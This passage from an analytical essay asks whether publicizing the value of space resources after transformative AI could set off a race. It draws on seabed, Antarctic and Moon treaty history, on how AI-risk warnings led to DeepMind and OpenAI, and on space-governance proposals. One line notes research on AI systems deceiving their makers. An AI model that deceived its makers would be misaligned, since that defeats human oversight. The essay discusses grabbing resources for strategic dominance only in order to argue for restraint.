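The talks led the members to adopt a convention in 1988 that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. The convention needed the approval of every country with a territorial claim, and in 1989 Australia and France refused. That year an Argentine supply ship had spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula and the *Exxon Valdez* had spilled oil in Alaska, and environmental groups were campaigning to make the continent a world park. In 1991 the members signed a protocol in Madrid that bans all mineral activity except research, with no fixed end date. From 2048 any voting member can call a conference to review it.

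Reports of oil made governments take Antarctic minerals seriously, but they replaced plans for regulated mining with a ban only after a separate campaign about a different danger. The ban was also easier to agree on because no company had a working oilfield to lose.

### The Moon Agreement

In 1970 Argentina proposed a treaty on the Moon's resources, and in December 1979 the UN General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement. It declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, and commits its parties to set up an international regime to govern mining once mining is about to become feasible. Its supporters gave more publicity to this principle of ownership than to how much there was to gain.

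The strongest response came from people who already hoped to live in space. The L5 Society, an American group founded in 1975, promoted the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plans for large orbiting settlements built from lunar material. Its members feared that an international regime would tax or forbid the mining they needed. They wrote to senators, and the society hired a Washington lawyer, Leigh Ratiner, who had run the Interior Department's Ocean Mining Administration and worked on the seabed negotiations. American diplomats had helped write the Moon Agreement, but the United States never signed it.

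The society later took much of the credit for the defeat of the Moon Agreement. But the politicians it lobbied already disliked the phrase "common heritage" because of the seabed negotiations. At a U.S. Congress hearing after the Geneva session of the Law of the Sea conference, the chairman had reported that members of the American delegation called the draft mining rules an "unmitigated disaster" for the country. Aerospace companies also objected to the Moon Agreement. The lobbying by a few thousand enthusiasts may have been decisive, or the Senate might have rejected the treaty anyway.

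Fewer than 20 countries have joined the Moon Agreement, and the United States, Russia and China have not. In April 2020 President Trump ordered the State Department to oppose any attempt to treat it as a statement of customary international law. The campaign for shared ownership did not cause a race to the Moon, but it harmed its own cause by giving opponents of restraint a specific text to organise against, years before anyone needed a rule on lunar mining.

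### How far these cases resemble space after transformative AI

The seabed needs two rows in a comparison, because oil near the coast and nodules in the deep ocean had such different histories.

| Resource | Who could use it at the time | Cost of a claim | Forum for agreement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and fish near the coast | Oil companies and fishing fleets, at once | A decree | No general conference until 1958 | National claims spread for decades and became law |
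| Deep-sea nodules | Nobody at a profit; a few companies could run tests | Over $1 billion for a mine, with doubtful title | A UN committee from December 1967 | Shared rules, a long dispute and no commercial mining |
| Antarctic oil and minerals | Nobody | An expedition or a station, which earned a vote but no land | Regular treaty meetings since 1961 | A voluntary halt, then a ban |
| The Moon | Nobody | Out of reach for any company | The UN committee on outer space | An agreement that few joined |

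Governments' claims ran far ahead of international agreement only near the coast, where announcing a claim cost almost nothing and companies could start drilling. The four examples are consistent with low cost and technical readiness having made the difference, but they differ in too many other ways to prove it. Space today looks more like the deep seabed than the coast. Nobody can yet build self-replicating industry there, however well publicized the stakes are, which is some reassurance for anyone publishing now.

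These cases become less reassuring as AI improves. Governments that looked closely at nodules or Antarctic oil found that extraction would not pay, so they gave up very little by holding back. A government that studied space industry after the arrival of transformative AI might find costs falling every month. The first company to reach the best nodule site would also have sold more nickel, but it could not have used the nickel to double its fleet each year. A country that came second would have lost some mining revenue but kept its place in the world. Officials who privately recognised a first-mover advantage in 1973 could therefore keep negotiating for nine more years without risking much. None of these cases shows what governments would do if they thought a nine-year delay would lose them most of the solar system.

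The Glomar Explorer is better evidence of what prompts imitation. That one ship drew more attention to seabed nodules than years of published estimates had, so a visible factory on the Moon would probably alarm rivals more than any paper about one. But those who reacted to the ship were mostly investors, who could sell their shares when the story proved false. A government that had started a crash programme because of a false report would find it harder to stop.

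Antarctica shows that a small group with a working forum can agree to wait even after hearing there may be oil. The group had frozen its members' territorial claims 14 years before gas was found there. The United Nations committee on outer space has more than 100 members and decides by consensus, so it would have trouble moving as quickly.

Restraint also might not last once the resource became valuable. Demand for battery metals has revived interest in nodules, and on 24 April 2025 President Trump signed an order encouraging companies to mine in international waters. However, Scientific American's *How Will Deep-Sea Mining, which Trump Just Fast-Tracked, Change the Ocean Forever?* notes that the International Seabed Authority governs mining there. The legal blog Völkerrechtsblog describes the order as a return to treating the ocean floor as a frontier for individual claims. Carbon Brief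 counts 31 countries that have called for a ban or a pause, mostly out of concern for marine life. The rules that grew out of Pardo's speech had about half a century to gather support before a major power had much reason to defy them, while rules for space might have only a few years.

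## What happened when the stakes of AI and bioweapons were publicized

The delegates who heard Pardo describe the seabed in 1967 could do little but negotiate, because nobody could yet mine it at a profit. But people who read warnings about AI could start a laboratory if they had enough money and a few good researchers, and some of those who took the warnings most seriously did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom did much to spread the warnings. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, had argued since the early 2000s that AI smarter than people could destroy them unless its makers first solved some very hard problems. Bostrom made a fuller case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he also argued that whoever built such an AI first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, the term Forethought now uses for complete dominance won through space. The book could leave readers afraid of the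 technology or of someone else getting it first.

### DeepMind's founders and their first investor

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, at a time when few researchers would discuss it. Legg told TIME that he became interested while working as a software engineer, when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and concluded that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He took this seriously enough to start a doctorate in 2003. Kurzweil's book is mostly a cheerful forecast, so the promise of AI seems to have drawn Legg in before any warning did. But he also had contact with the people giving the warnings, and in 2011 he repeated his forecast in an interview on LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky had started.

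The warnings did more to help DeepMind get funding. In 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the investor Peter Thiel funded. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and he really needed one minute with Thiel. An account on LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, adds that Yudkowsky hosted the conference and that Hassabis secured Thiel's backing after meeting him there.

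Hassabis had already decided to build AGI and wanted Thiel's money, so the conference gave him only an introduction. He might have got one elsewhere, or found another investor, though not many were interested in AGI in 2010. People worried about AI provided only a small part of the later investment. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk, invested only in later rounds and has said his fund ended up with about 1% of DeepMind. Google bought the company in January 2014, months before Bostrom's book appeared, so the book played no part in its founding.

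Legg also told job applicants in interviews how soon AGI might arrive and what dangers it might bring, to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future, but she worked there anyway.

### OpenAI's founders

The evidence is better for OpenAI, because a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman made many of the founders' private emails public. In early 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject. On 25 May he emailed Musk, who had publicly recommended the book the previous summer. In the email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman said he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing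 AI and had concluded that the answer was "almost definitely not", so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. OpenAI was announced that December.

Altman reasoned like the government in the earlier two-player example that is certain its rival will grab. He accepted that AI was dangerous but thought nobody could hold it back, so he concluded that he should join in. Musk was also worried about a rival. *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, from the AI policy news site Transformer, quotes his view that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. Two of his co-founders wrote that he feared Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship.

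The founders did take some of the caution seriously. In an email of 20 November 2015, which OpenAI has published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. But within days of the launch, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) objected that Musk and Altman kept asking who would use a superhuman AI, when Bostrom's fear was that nobody would be able to control it. A warning that nobody might control the technology had become a worry about who would own it, and a warning about space could change in the same way. Readers told that a scramble would be a disaster for everybody might remember only that somebody is going to own most of the Sun's output.

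Altman later gave Yudkowsky much of the credit. On 3 February 2023 he posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". The same post, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), credited Yudkowsky with getting many people in the field interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded, and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know about his own company, but he was writing more than seven years later and needling a man who had recently blamed people like Altman for endangering humanity. The 2015 emails are more reliable evidence, and they suggest that the warnings had shaped how the founders thought about AI, while fear of Google gave them a reason to act at once.

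OpenAI's effect is harder to judge. Google already owned DeepMind and had a large AI team besides, and striking results in image recognition had been drawing money into the field since 2012. Google researchers introduced the basic design of today's language models in 2017, so someone would very probably have built such models without OpenAI. But the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 hurried OpenAI's rivals, and the same worries helped produce more companies. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic. In March 2023 Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, and signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

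The warnings probably affected how many companies competed, and who ran them, more than whether anyone would build powerful AI. That is still serious, because extra competitors make a race riskier in most of the formal models. Musk's involvement also matters for space because he controls SpaceX. He has twice started a competing AI company despite his public worries about AI.

### Aschenbrenner and the call for a Manhattan Project

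Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that superhuman AI might be only a few years away, that it would decide the military balance, and that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually notice. He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and electricity. Part of the essay also discussed how hard it would be to control such systems.

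In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, made AGI the subject of its top annual recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). The timing and the shared comparison to the Manhattan Project could suggest that Aschenbrenner influenced the recommendation, and some people who worry about AI credited him at the time.

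No published email, interview or draft seems to show that Aschenbrenner influenced the 2024 recommendation, and Altman had already used the Manhattan Project comparison in 2015. According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that he was using the story as a sales pitch. In 2021 another federal commission, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners behind the 2024 recommendation, based his argument on the general history of powerful technologies. He also advised the head of Palantir, which sells AI to the military. Aschenbrenner may have made the idea more respectable, but the commissioners could have reached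 it without him.

The next administration took a different view of AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction", and the 2025 AI Action Plan focused on removing regulations and getting other countries to adopt American technology. Aschenbrenner had more visible success with investors, who could act on his warning without a vote in Congress. Shortly after publishing the essay, he started a hedge fund of the same name that invests in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer reports that it now manages over $1.5 billion.

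Staff appointments are a better-documented route from the literature on AI risk to government policy. Transformer describes how, after ChatGPT's release, American policy circles took up the ideas that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage. Some of the officials behind the October 2022 limits on selling advanced chips to China had earlier worked on these questions. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Even here, it is unclear whether policy would have been different without that literature. The chip controls came a month before ChatGPT, and the government justified them mainly by citing China's military modernisation, a reason that would have appealed to officials who had never heard of AGI. Transformer discloses that its main funder financed some of the organisations it describes.

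For someone deciding whether to brief officials on space, the appointments matter more than the essay. A few people who know an argument well and then take government jobs may have more effect than a large audience. They can also bring the argument's case for winning into government without its case for restraint.

### Whether talk of a race is itself dangerous

In late 2017, before most of this happened, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of describing AI development as a race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They warned that these risks include cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They wanted researchers to find ways to describe the rush towards powerful AI that encourage collaboration.

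Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the point in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019). He listed what might make a race to AGI different from ordinary competition: it might seem imminent, leave no room for many winners, and let someone achieve unassailable leadership. He wrote "Beliefs matter" under these. The same list would also work as an argument for claiming space early. Constant talk of a race also makes each government think its rival is more likely to grab space, whatever the rival is actually doing.

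American politicians often describe AI development as an arms race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this framing led politicians to sacrifice regulation, and it gives examples from both parties. At a Senate hearing in 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell agreed that they wanted to win. In his farewell address, President Biden warned that AI could create new threats but insisted that America must lead its development.

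It is hard to show that the language changed a decision. When California considered a 2024 bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but he stressed a different objection, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Technology companies wanted lighter rules in any case, and Mark Zuckerberg was already using China as an argument against restrictions in 2018. In cases like these, people may talk of a race to justify something they would have sought anyway.

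Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same fear in a series of essays from the University of Cambridge. So far, though, mainly the United States seems to be racing, and years of American talk about what the winner would gain have evidently not persuaded the Chinese government to commit everything to winning. According to Transformer, China's main blueprint for AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In its 2026 five-year plan, the government promises only to explore ways of developing it, and it has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones, although the chip controls may have left them little choice.

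The talk may still have made agreement harder. Samm Sacks, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one anecdote, but hostile language in one country could plausibly weaken supporters of restraint in another.

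An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, raises a more basic objection to the framing. It argues that the economic case for racing is weak because AI products have few of the network effects that let a first mover keep its market. A description of a race can be wrong about the prize as well as the competitors, and correcting a mistake about the prize may calm people more than changing the vocabulary.

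### Experiments and polls on race framing

The most relevant experiment is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey of Americans that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in January 2019. They told all respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China, then randomly assigned them to read one of three short news articles or none.

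| Article | Argument | Person quoted | Change in support for more military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | Comparison group |
| Nationalist | The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead | A senior National Security Council official | Little |
| Risks of a race | A race could increase the risk of catastrophic war | Elon Musk | Down 27% |
| Common humanity | The same risk of war, with an appeal to use AI for everyone's good | Stephen Hawking | Little |

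Everyone then rated two statements. One favoured more investment in military AI even if that worsened the race, and the other favoured cooperation with China even if America gave up some advantages. On average people weakly agreed with both, and their answers were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). The article about the risks of a race reduced support for military investment, and its readers were more likely to see the two policies as conflicting. None of the articles changed support for cooperation much.

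This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to warn about a race. A nationalist message did little to make people more hawkish, while one warning made them less hawkish. But the other article also warned of catastrophic war and had little effect, so the danger alone can't explain the result. More importantly, everybody in the experiment had been told that a race was beginning, so it can't measure the effect of announcing one. The participants were also members of the public rather than people who run weapons programmes.

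Nobody seems to have tested a message about a prize that one country could capture. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports the closest experiment, in which 2,142 Americans were randomly given positive or negative information about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. Everyone can share environmental gains, so these results don't show how people respond to rivalry, but they are a reason to suspect that a glowing account of what space contains would weaken support for limits on using it.

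Recent polls show that Americans want their country to lead in AI but are also willing to risk that lead. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. RAND, in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, judges that public opinion matches the White House's position, at least for now. But when pollsters ask about the trade-off directly, respondents tend to favour caution. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a similar result, although a campaign by artists' organisations that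 favours such guardrails paid for that poll. Support for domestic rules doesn't guarantee support for a treaty with China.

### What the warnings did for safety

The writing that helped recruit AI companies also created a field of research on how to keep AI under control. Legg led DeepMind's technical safety team for years, and told TIME in 2023 that he saw a 70% chance of solving the central problem by 2028. Such teams might have appeared eventually without Yudkowsky or Bostrom, because companies need products that do what customers ask. But it is much less likely that anyone would have spent the 2010s studying how a system might deceive its makers, since no system could do this at the time.

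Laws came much later. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, said they now expected human-level AI within 5 to 20 years, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that from pandemics and nuclear war. That October, Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and in November Britain held an international summit on AI safety. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that the warnings distract from harms AI is already doing, and criticizes governments for setting up task forces and drafting rules for hypothetical future systems. A critic who regrets this result has little reason to exaggerate it, so the article is useful evidence that the warnings influenced policy.

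The warnings were only part of the cause, though. Bostrom's book had been out for nine years by then, and ChatGPT for less than one. Millions of people had used ChatGPT, which probably influenced politicians more than any argument about future machines, much as the *Glomar Explorer* had done more for seabed mining than the published estimates. Because of the earlier writers, governments had researchers and proposals to turn to once they became interested.

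President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful new model. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said the model showed how competitive the AI race was and that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

Public concern has lasted longer. A poll in July 2023 found 62% of Americans concerned about AI and 21% excited, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania describes concern in 2026 as bipartisan. In its survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Much of that opposition is about electricity bills, which would worry people even if nobody had written about superintelligence. By 2026, people inside the AI companies were also calling for slower development, and the United Nations was calling for international oversight. That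 spring, Transformer reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI.

The order of events is worrying for space. OpenAI started about 18 months after Bostrom's book appeared, while the first American order on the most powerful models took more than nine years and lasted 15 months. Rules take longer because a government has to win over many people with conflicting interests, while a founder needs to persuade only a few investors. If publicity about space worked at the same speeds, companies would have years to build before any rules arrived. That delay might be tolerable while space industry grows slowly, but an industry that doubled every eight months would grow more than 500-fold in six years.

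### Al-Qaeda's letter

People who study information hazards often cite a letter that suggests a warning gave terrorists the idea of pursuing chemical and biological weapons. The letter was on an al-Qaeda computer that *The Wall Street Journal* obtained after the Taliban fell in 2001. Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second-in-command, wrote it to its military commander, Mohammed Atef, in a message dated 15 April 1999. In the published English translation, Zawahiri wrote that his side had noticed these weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", because the enemy kept worrying aloud about how simple they were to make.

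Direct evidence of an attention hazard is rare, and this is about as direct as such evidence can be, because a leader was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to flatter the people who had given the warnings. Historians have nothing as explicit for the seabed, and Altman's post about Yudkowsky is weaker evidence because it was a public remark made during an argument.

But the letter can't be literally true. A Japanese cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway had made headlines around the world, and Osama bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty before Zawahiri wrote. The leaders already wanted to kill on a large scale, and Zawahiri was probably trying to get Atef to take one method more seriously. The warnings may have persuaded Zawahiri that the weapons were within reach, which is still a harm, but a smaller one than creating the motive.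 He did not say which warnings he meant, and a single letter can't show what the group would have done without them. Silence would also have had a downside, because public concern led the United States to stockpile medicines against such attacks.

The comparison is limited because governments and companies interested in space are not looking for ways to kill people. By his own account, Zawahiri took notice because his enemies worried that a terrible weapon was also easy to make. Most writing about cosmic stakes describes how much there is to gain and lets readers assume it would be very hard to get. Stone's remark that a Dyson swarm might be easier to build than expected was an exception.

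## What publicity could gain for restraint agreements

Rules for space might take less time to develop than rules for AI did, because far fewer people work on them. 80,000 Hours estimates in its career guide that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance, and that fewer than five study it with a focus on the very long run. An advocate could change what people in this field discuss without the public hearing of it.

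### From awareness to agreement

Awareness leads to restraint only if a series of other people then make decisions, and most of those decisions need a small audience.

| What has to happen | Who has to be convinced | Need for wide publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists accept that space industry could grow very fast | A few dozen space lawyers and officials | Little |
| A government raises the subject in a negotiation | One delegation and the ministry that instructs it | Little |
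| Drafters write workable rules | Space lawyers, with help from engineers | Little |
| Governments accept the rules | Ministers and, for a treaty, often legislatures | Some |
| People see a large grab as a violation and resist it | Rival governments, allies and voters | A lot |

A private briefing falls short on the bottom row. A lawyer can write a rule against taking more than a fair share of the sunlight, but it deters a government only if others would notice a breach and object. Voters who have never heard that anyone might claim the Sun's output won't punish a leader for doing it. Publicity can wait until the rule is drafted, though, and it can describe the limit without dwelling on the size of the prize.

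In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, MacAskill argued for reaching experts in space law and policy, noting that there are not many of them. When Wiblin imagined persuading a dozen, MacAskill replied that they needn't be completely persuaded, as long as they took the idea really seriously. But he acknowledged that it could be hard to build a reputation on the subject. People who campaign early for the rights of AI systems look more prophetic as AI improves, whereas in space governance almost nothing happens and then suddenly a lot does. A lawyer who took up the subject now might look foolish for years and then have only a few months to be useful.

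### MacAskill's proposals

In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill suggests explaining to space law experts why AI could greatly speed up technological progress and how easily machines could then spread through space.

MacAskill would also promote norms for small uses of space resources that would still be desirable at a large scale. A rule that companies own whatever they dig up may be tolerable for a few tonnes of lunar ice, but with self-replicating industry it would give whole asteroids to whoever dug fastest. A limit on the share of a deposit that one company may take would work at either scale. His own example is settling which private uses would violate the Outer Space Treaty. Small cases set precedents even when nobody intends them to. Stone, for example, cited the return of asteroid samples as evidence that a swarm would be legal.

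MacAskill also wants at least some public discussion of large-scale uses, so that countries and companies have a default when they start negotiating. Finnveden saw similar value in early proposals. But a bad default can last, as Pardo's inflated figures did at the seabed talks.

Some of the rules MacAskill suggests would take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of very rapid AI progress or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's, so a government that thinks rapid expansion is unrealistic would expect to give up nothing by signing.

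The 1% figure is an illustration and would need careful definition. The space industry already makes up about 0.6% of the world economy, according to an estimate cited by Stone and colleagues, so growth in ordinary satellite services could trigger the rule before asteroid mining began. If the rule counted only mining, manufacturing and solar power in space, those industries would have to grow from about $5 billion to over $1 trillion, or nearly eight doublings, to trigger it. Even then, machines that made more machines and sold nothing might hardly appear in the economic statistics. If the limit were instead on the energy collected or the mass of equipment, a breach would be harder to miss.

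The trigger might also come late. An industry at 1% of the size of Earth's economy needs fewer than seven doublings to match it. That would take about four and a half years if the industry doubled every eight months, but less than seven months if it doubled every month. A dormant clause would therefore have to specify the limits in advance, because a promise to start negotiating at 1% could leave too little time.

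Another proposal would add a clause to new laws or treaties making travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything outside it, conditional on international agreement. MacAskill thinks an advocate might get this adopted without much pushback. In the interview, he credited Toby Ord with a similar idea, an agreement not to send spacecraft out of the solar system without approval from a body such as the United Nations. This could delay a scramble for other stars, but it would not stop anyone from building a Dyson swarm around the Sun.

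MacAskill also favours agreements that expire unless governments renew them. His precedent is Intelsat, the multinational project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members started under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped attract countries other than the United States. But an industry that doubled every eight months would grow more than 11,000-fold in those nine years. MacAskill suggests that an agreement could instead expire after a set amount of computing, so it would end sooner if AI sped everything up.

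He had not vetted any of these ideas deeply, and expected many of the suggestions in his essay to be misguided or even harmful.

### Whether a rule would restrain the leader

A country with a short lead in AI could surround the Sun with solar collectors without attacking anyone or making any other country poorer. MacAskill told Wiblin that this worried him because rivals could stop it only by using force against a country that was peacefully taking unclaimed resources. He thought the leader's decision to go ahead could depend on whether the law clearly let anyone grab space resources or clearly treated doing so as stealing. Voters in a democracy might object to breaking an agreement, and other governments could more credibly threaten to intervene.

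Wiblin doubted that any of this would matter, because a country in the lead would find the temptation overwhelming whatever it had promised. But he added that if the lead were modest, the rest of the world could still unite to stop the grab, and would be more likely to do so if the country had broken an explicit agreement. MacAskill agreed, and noted that the United States chose not to use its nuclear advantage after the Second World War to try to dominate the world. Wiblin objected that this would have taken much more violence than claiming space, and MacAskill accepted the point. The precedent is therefore weak, since a reluctance to kill huge numbers of people would not stop anyone from building solar collectors.

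The earlier example of two governments helps show which penalties would fail to deter a grab as the prize grows. Suppose again that value rises in proportion to resources and that the rival is sure to hold back. With a prize of 1,000, an equal split is worth 500, and a grab is worth 800 minus a loss of 30. A rule would have to raise that loss above 300 to make holding back better. With a prize of 10,000, the loss would have to exceed 3,000. Embarrassment, lawsuits and fixed fines don't grow with the prize, so Wiblin's objection holds for them. Resistance that takes away a share of the gains does grow with it. If other countries could limit the grabber to half the prize, grabbing would be a mistake however large the prize was.

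A rule's value therefore depends on other countries' ability to act on it. They would have a reasonable chance in Forethought's serious case, but in its decisive case they could do little more than complain. They would also have to act quickly, because if the leader's industry doubled every month, a coalition that took six months to agree on a response would face an industry 64 times as large as when it began talking.

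MacAskill would prefer governments to agree before they know who will be ahead. The United States leads China in AI, he said, but nobody should be 99% certain who will lead when space resources become worth taking. Each country therefore has a reason to accept a guaranteed share, perhaps in proportion to its GDP. This argument is strongest for countries that doubt they will win. A share based on GDP would give the United States about a quarter of the resources, yet it may soon have nearly all of the world's launch capacity. An American official who was 90% sure of winning would accept a quarter only if anything beyond that were worth little to the country.

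### The talks in Vienna

The most obvious place to propose a rule is a working group on space resources within the UN committee on outer space. The group has a five-year plan that ends in 2027, according to the UN space office's page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*. The group's main task is to write initial recommended principles. The committee would have to approve them by consensus, and the General Assembly might then adopt them as a resolution. The group can also recommend further work, including new rules and ways of sharing benefits.

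In July 2025 the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, in *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, put square brackets around wording that delegates had not settled. They moved the most disputed provisions to a separate part. Several passages would affect large-scale industry:

- Countries would have to give due regard to the interests of those that cannot yet use space resources but may wish to later.
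- Countries could revise the principles as activities in space develop.
- A disputed provision would have countries avoid using up the resources at a site or destroying a celestial body.
- Another disputed provision would establish that extracting resources does not inherently amount to national appropriation.
- Bracketed words in the definition of space resources would exclude satellite orbits, radio spectrum and solar energy.

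If the exclusion of solar energy survived, the principles would cover the rock used to build solar collectors but not the sunlight they collected, which is most of what there is to gain. Delegates may have had ordinary reasons for the exclusion. Countries already coordinate radio frequencies through another UN agency, and nobody thinks a solar panel on a lunar lander takes anything from others. A specialist who understood Dyson swarms would see the problem and could ask delegates to remove the two-word exclusion without discussing cosmic stakes. The provision on revising the principles would be a natural place for a threshold like MacAskill's.

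The group has moved slowly. The Open Lunar Foundation, a lunar policy non-profit, reported modest progress in its *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025), with countries still divided over what counts as a space resource. According to the National Space Society's *NSS COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025), some governments wanted new binding agreements, while others thought the Outer Space Treaty was enough. Freeland and Ahmed issued further versions in October and December 2025. The October version still left open whether extraction counts as appropriation, as Space Renaissance International noted in its *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025).

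Freeland described the next steps at an April 2026 meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. He and Ahmed were to send governments a consolidated draft by early September. The group would then hold up to six meetings, starting on 24 September, and try to reach consensus by 2027. Advocates who wanted to change the text would therefore have little time, although the group's recommendations for further work could keep the subject under discussion.

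American policy makes a binding treaty unlikely. At the same session, according to another United Nations transcript, the US delegate called the existing legal framework effective and said countries did not need further binding agreements on the fundamental issues. The United States was willing to discuss non-binding principles. It had signed up nine more countries to the Artemis Accords since the previous session, for a total of 61. The committee needs consensus, so American opposition is enough to block a treaty there.

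Non-binding principles could still help governments recognise a grab as a violation, but governments would find it harder to justify threatening force over a broken recommendation than over a broken treaty. Some delegations want more than non-binding principles. Greece suggested that the working group learn from the regimes for the seabed, Antarctica and radio frequencies. These all deal with places or resources that no country owns, so delegates will already know the idea of managing access to them.

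### How seeking an agreement could provoke claims

A call for limits can encourage people to act before the limits take effect. The United States raised this objection to the seabed moratorium of 1969. A space agreement that protected existing sites would create the same incentive, as would a rule that took effect at 1% if whoever held the best places at that point could keep them.

Governments might also build up their strength to get better terms. Davies, Francois and Polanco modelled this in *Space Pirates, or, Subsidizing Industrial Sabotage in Outer Space* (2024), which they revised in 2026 as *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce*. In their model, two governments each have one space company. Each government first announces a subsidy that would make it cheaper for its company to build "gunships", which stand for any means of seizing resources or obstructing a competitor.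 The governments then negotiate a treaty that bans gunships and divides the resources. Both know that without a treaty the companies would fight, and each company's chance of winning would equal its share of all the gunships.

The first country's share under the treaty is

share = g/(g + g*) + [αm* − (1 − α)m]/c

where g and g* are the fleets the two companies would build without a treaty, m and m* are what those fleets would cost before subsidies, c is the total value of the resources, and α is the first country's bargaining strength, from 0 to 1. The term g/(g + g*) is what the first country could expect to win by fighting. The rest of the formula divides the money both sides save by not building fleets.

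If the countries bargain equally well and the cost of a fleet rises with the square of its size, the model gives these results:

| Subsidies | First country's share under the treaty | Part of the prize that fleets would cost without a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% |
| First country alone pays half the cost | 52.5% | 36% |
| Both pay half | 50% | 50% |
| Both pay half, and the first can build at a quarter of the other's cost | 67% | 44% |

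A government that subsidises alone gets a slightly better deal. If both subsidise, neither gains, and a fight would waste twice as much as without subsidies. Yet neither can safely stop, and Davies and colleagues prove that having no subsidies is never an equilibrium. Because the country with cheaper technology gets more than half, they expect today's space powers to dictate how the world divides space resources.

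The governments in the model always reach a treaty, so the model leaves out the worst outcome. Nobody builds the gunships, and the subsidies cost nothing. A real government would probably have to build some of this capacity to be believed, and the capacity would remain if the talks failed. The model also has only two countries, so it leaves out the coalition of other countries that MacAskill's argument depends on.

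The model gives little direct support to the idea that publicizing a larger prize would make governments subsidise more heavily. In the main equilibrium, each government pays a fraction of the cost equal to its bargaining strength, whatever the resources are worth, although the fleets they threaten to build grow with the prize. Outside the model, governments must pay for preparation before they know whether there will be a treaty. Gaining an extra 2.5% of the solar system would certainly cover that expense, while an extra 2.5% of a few lunar mines might not.

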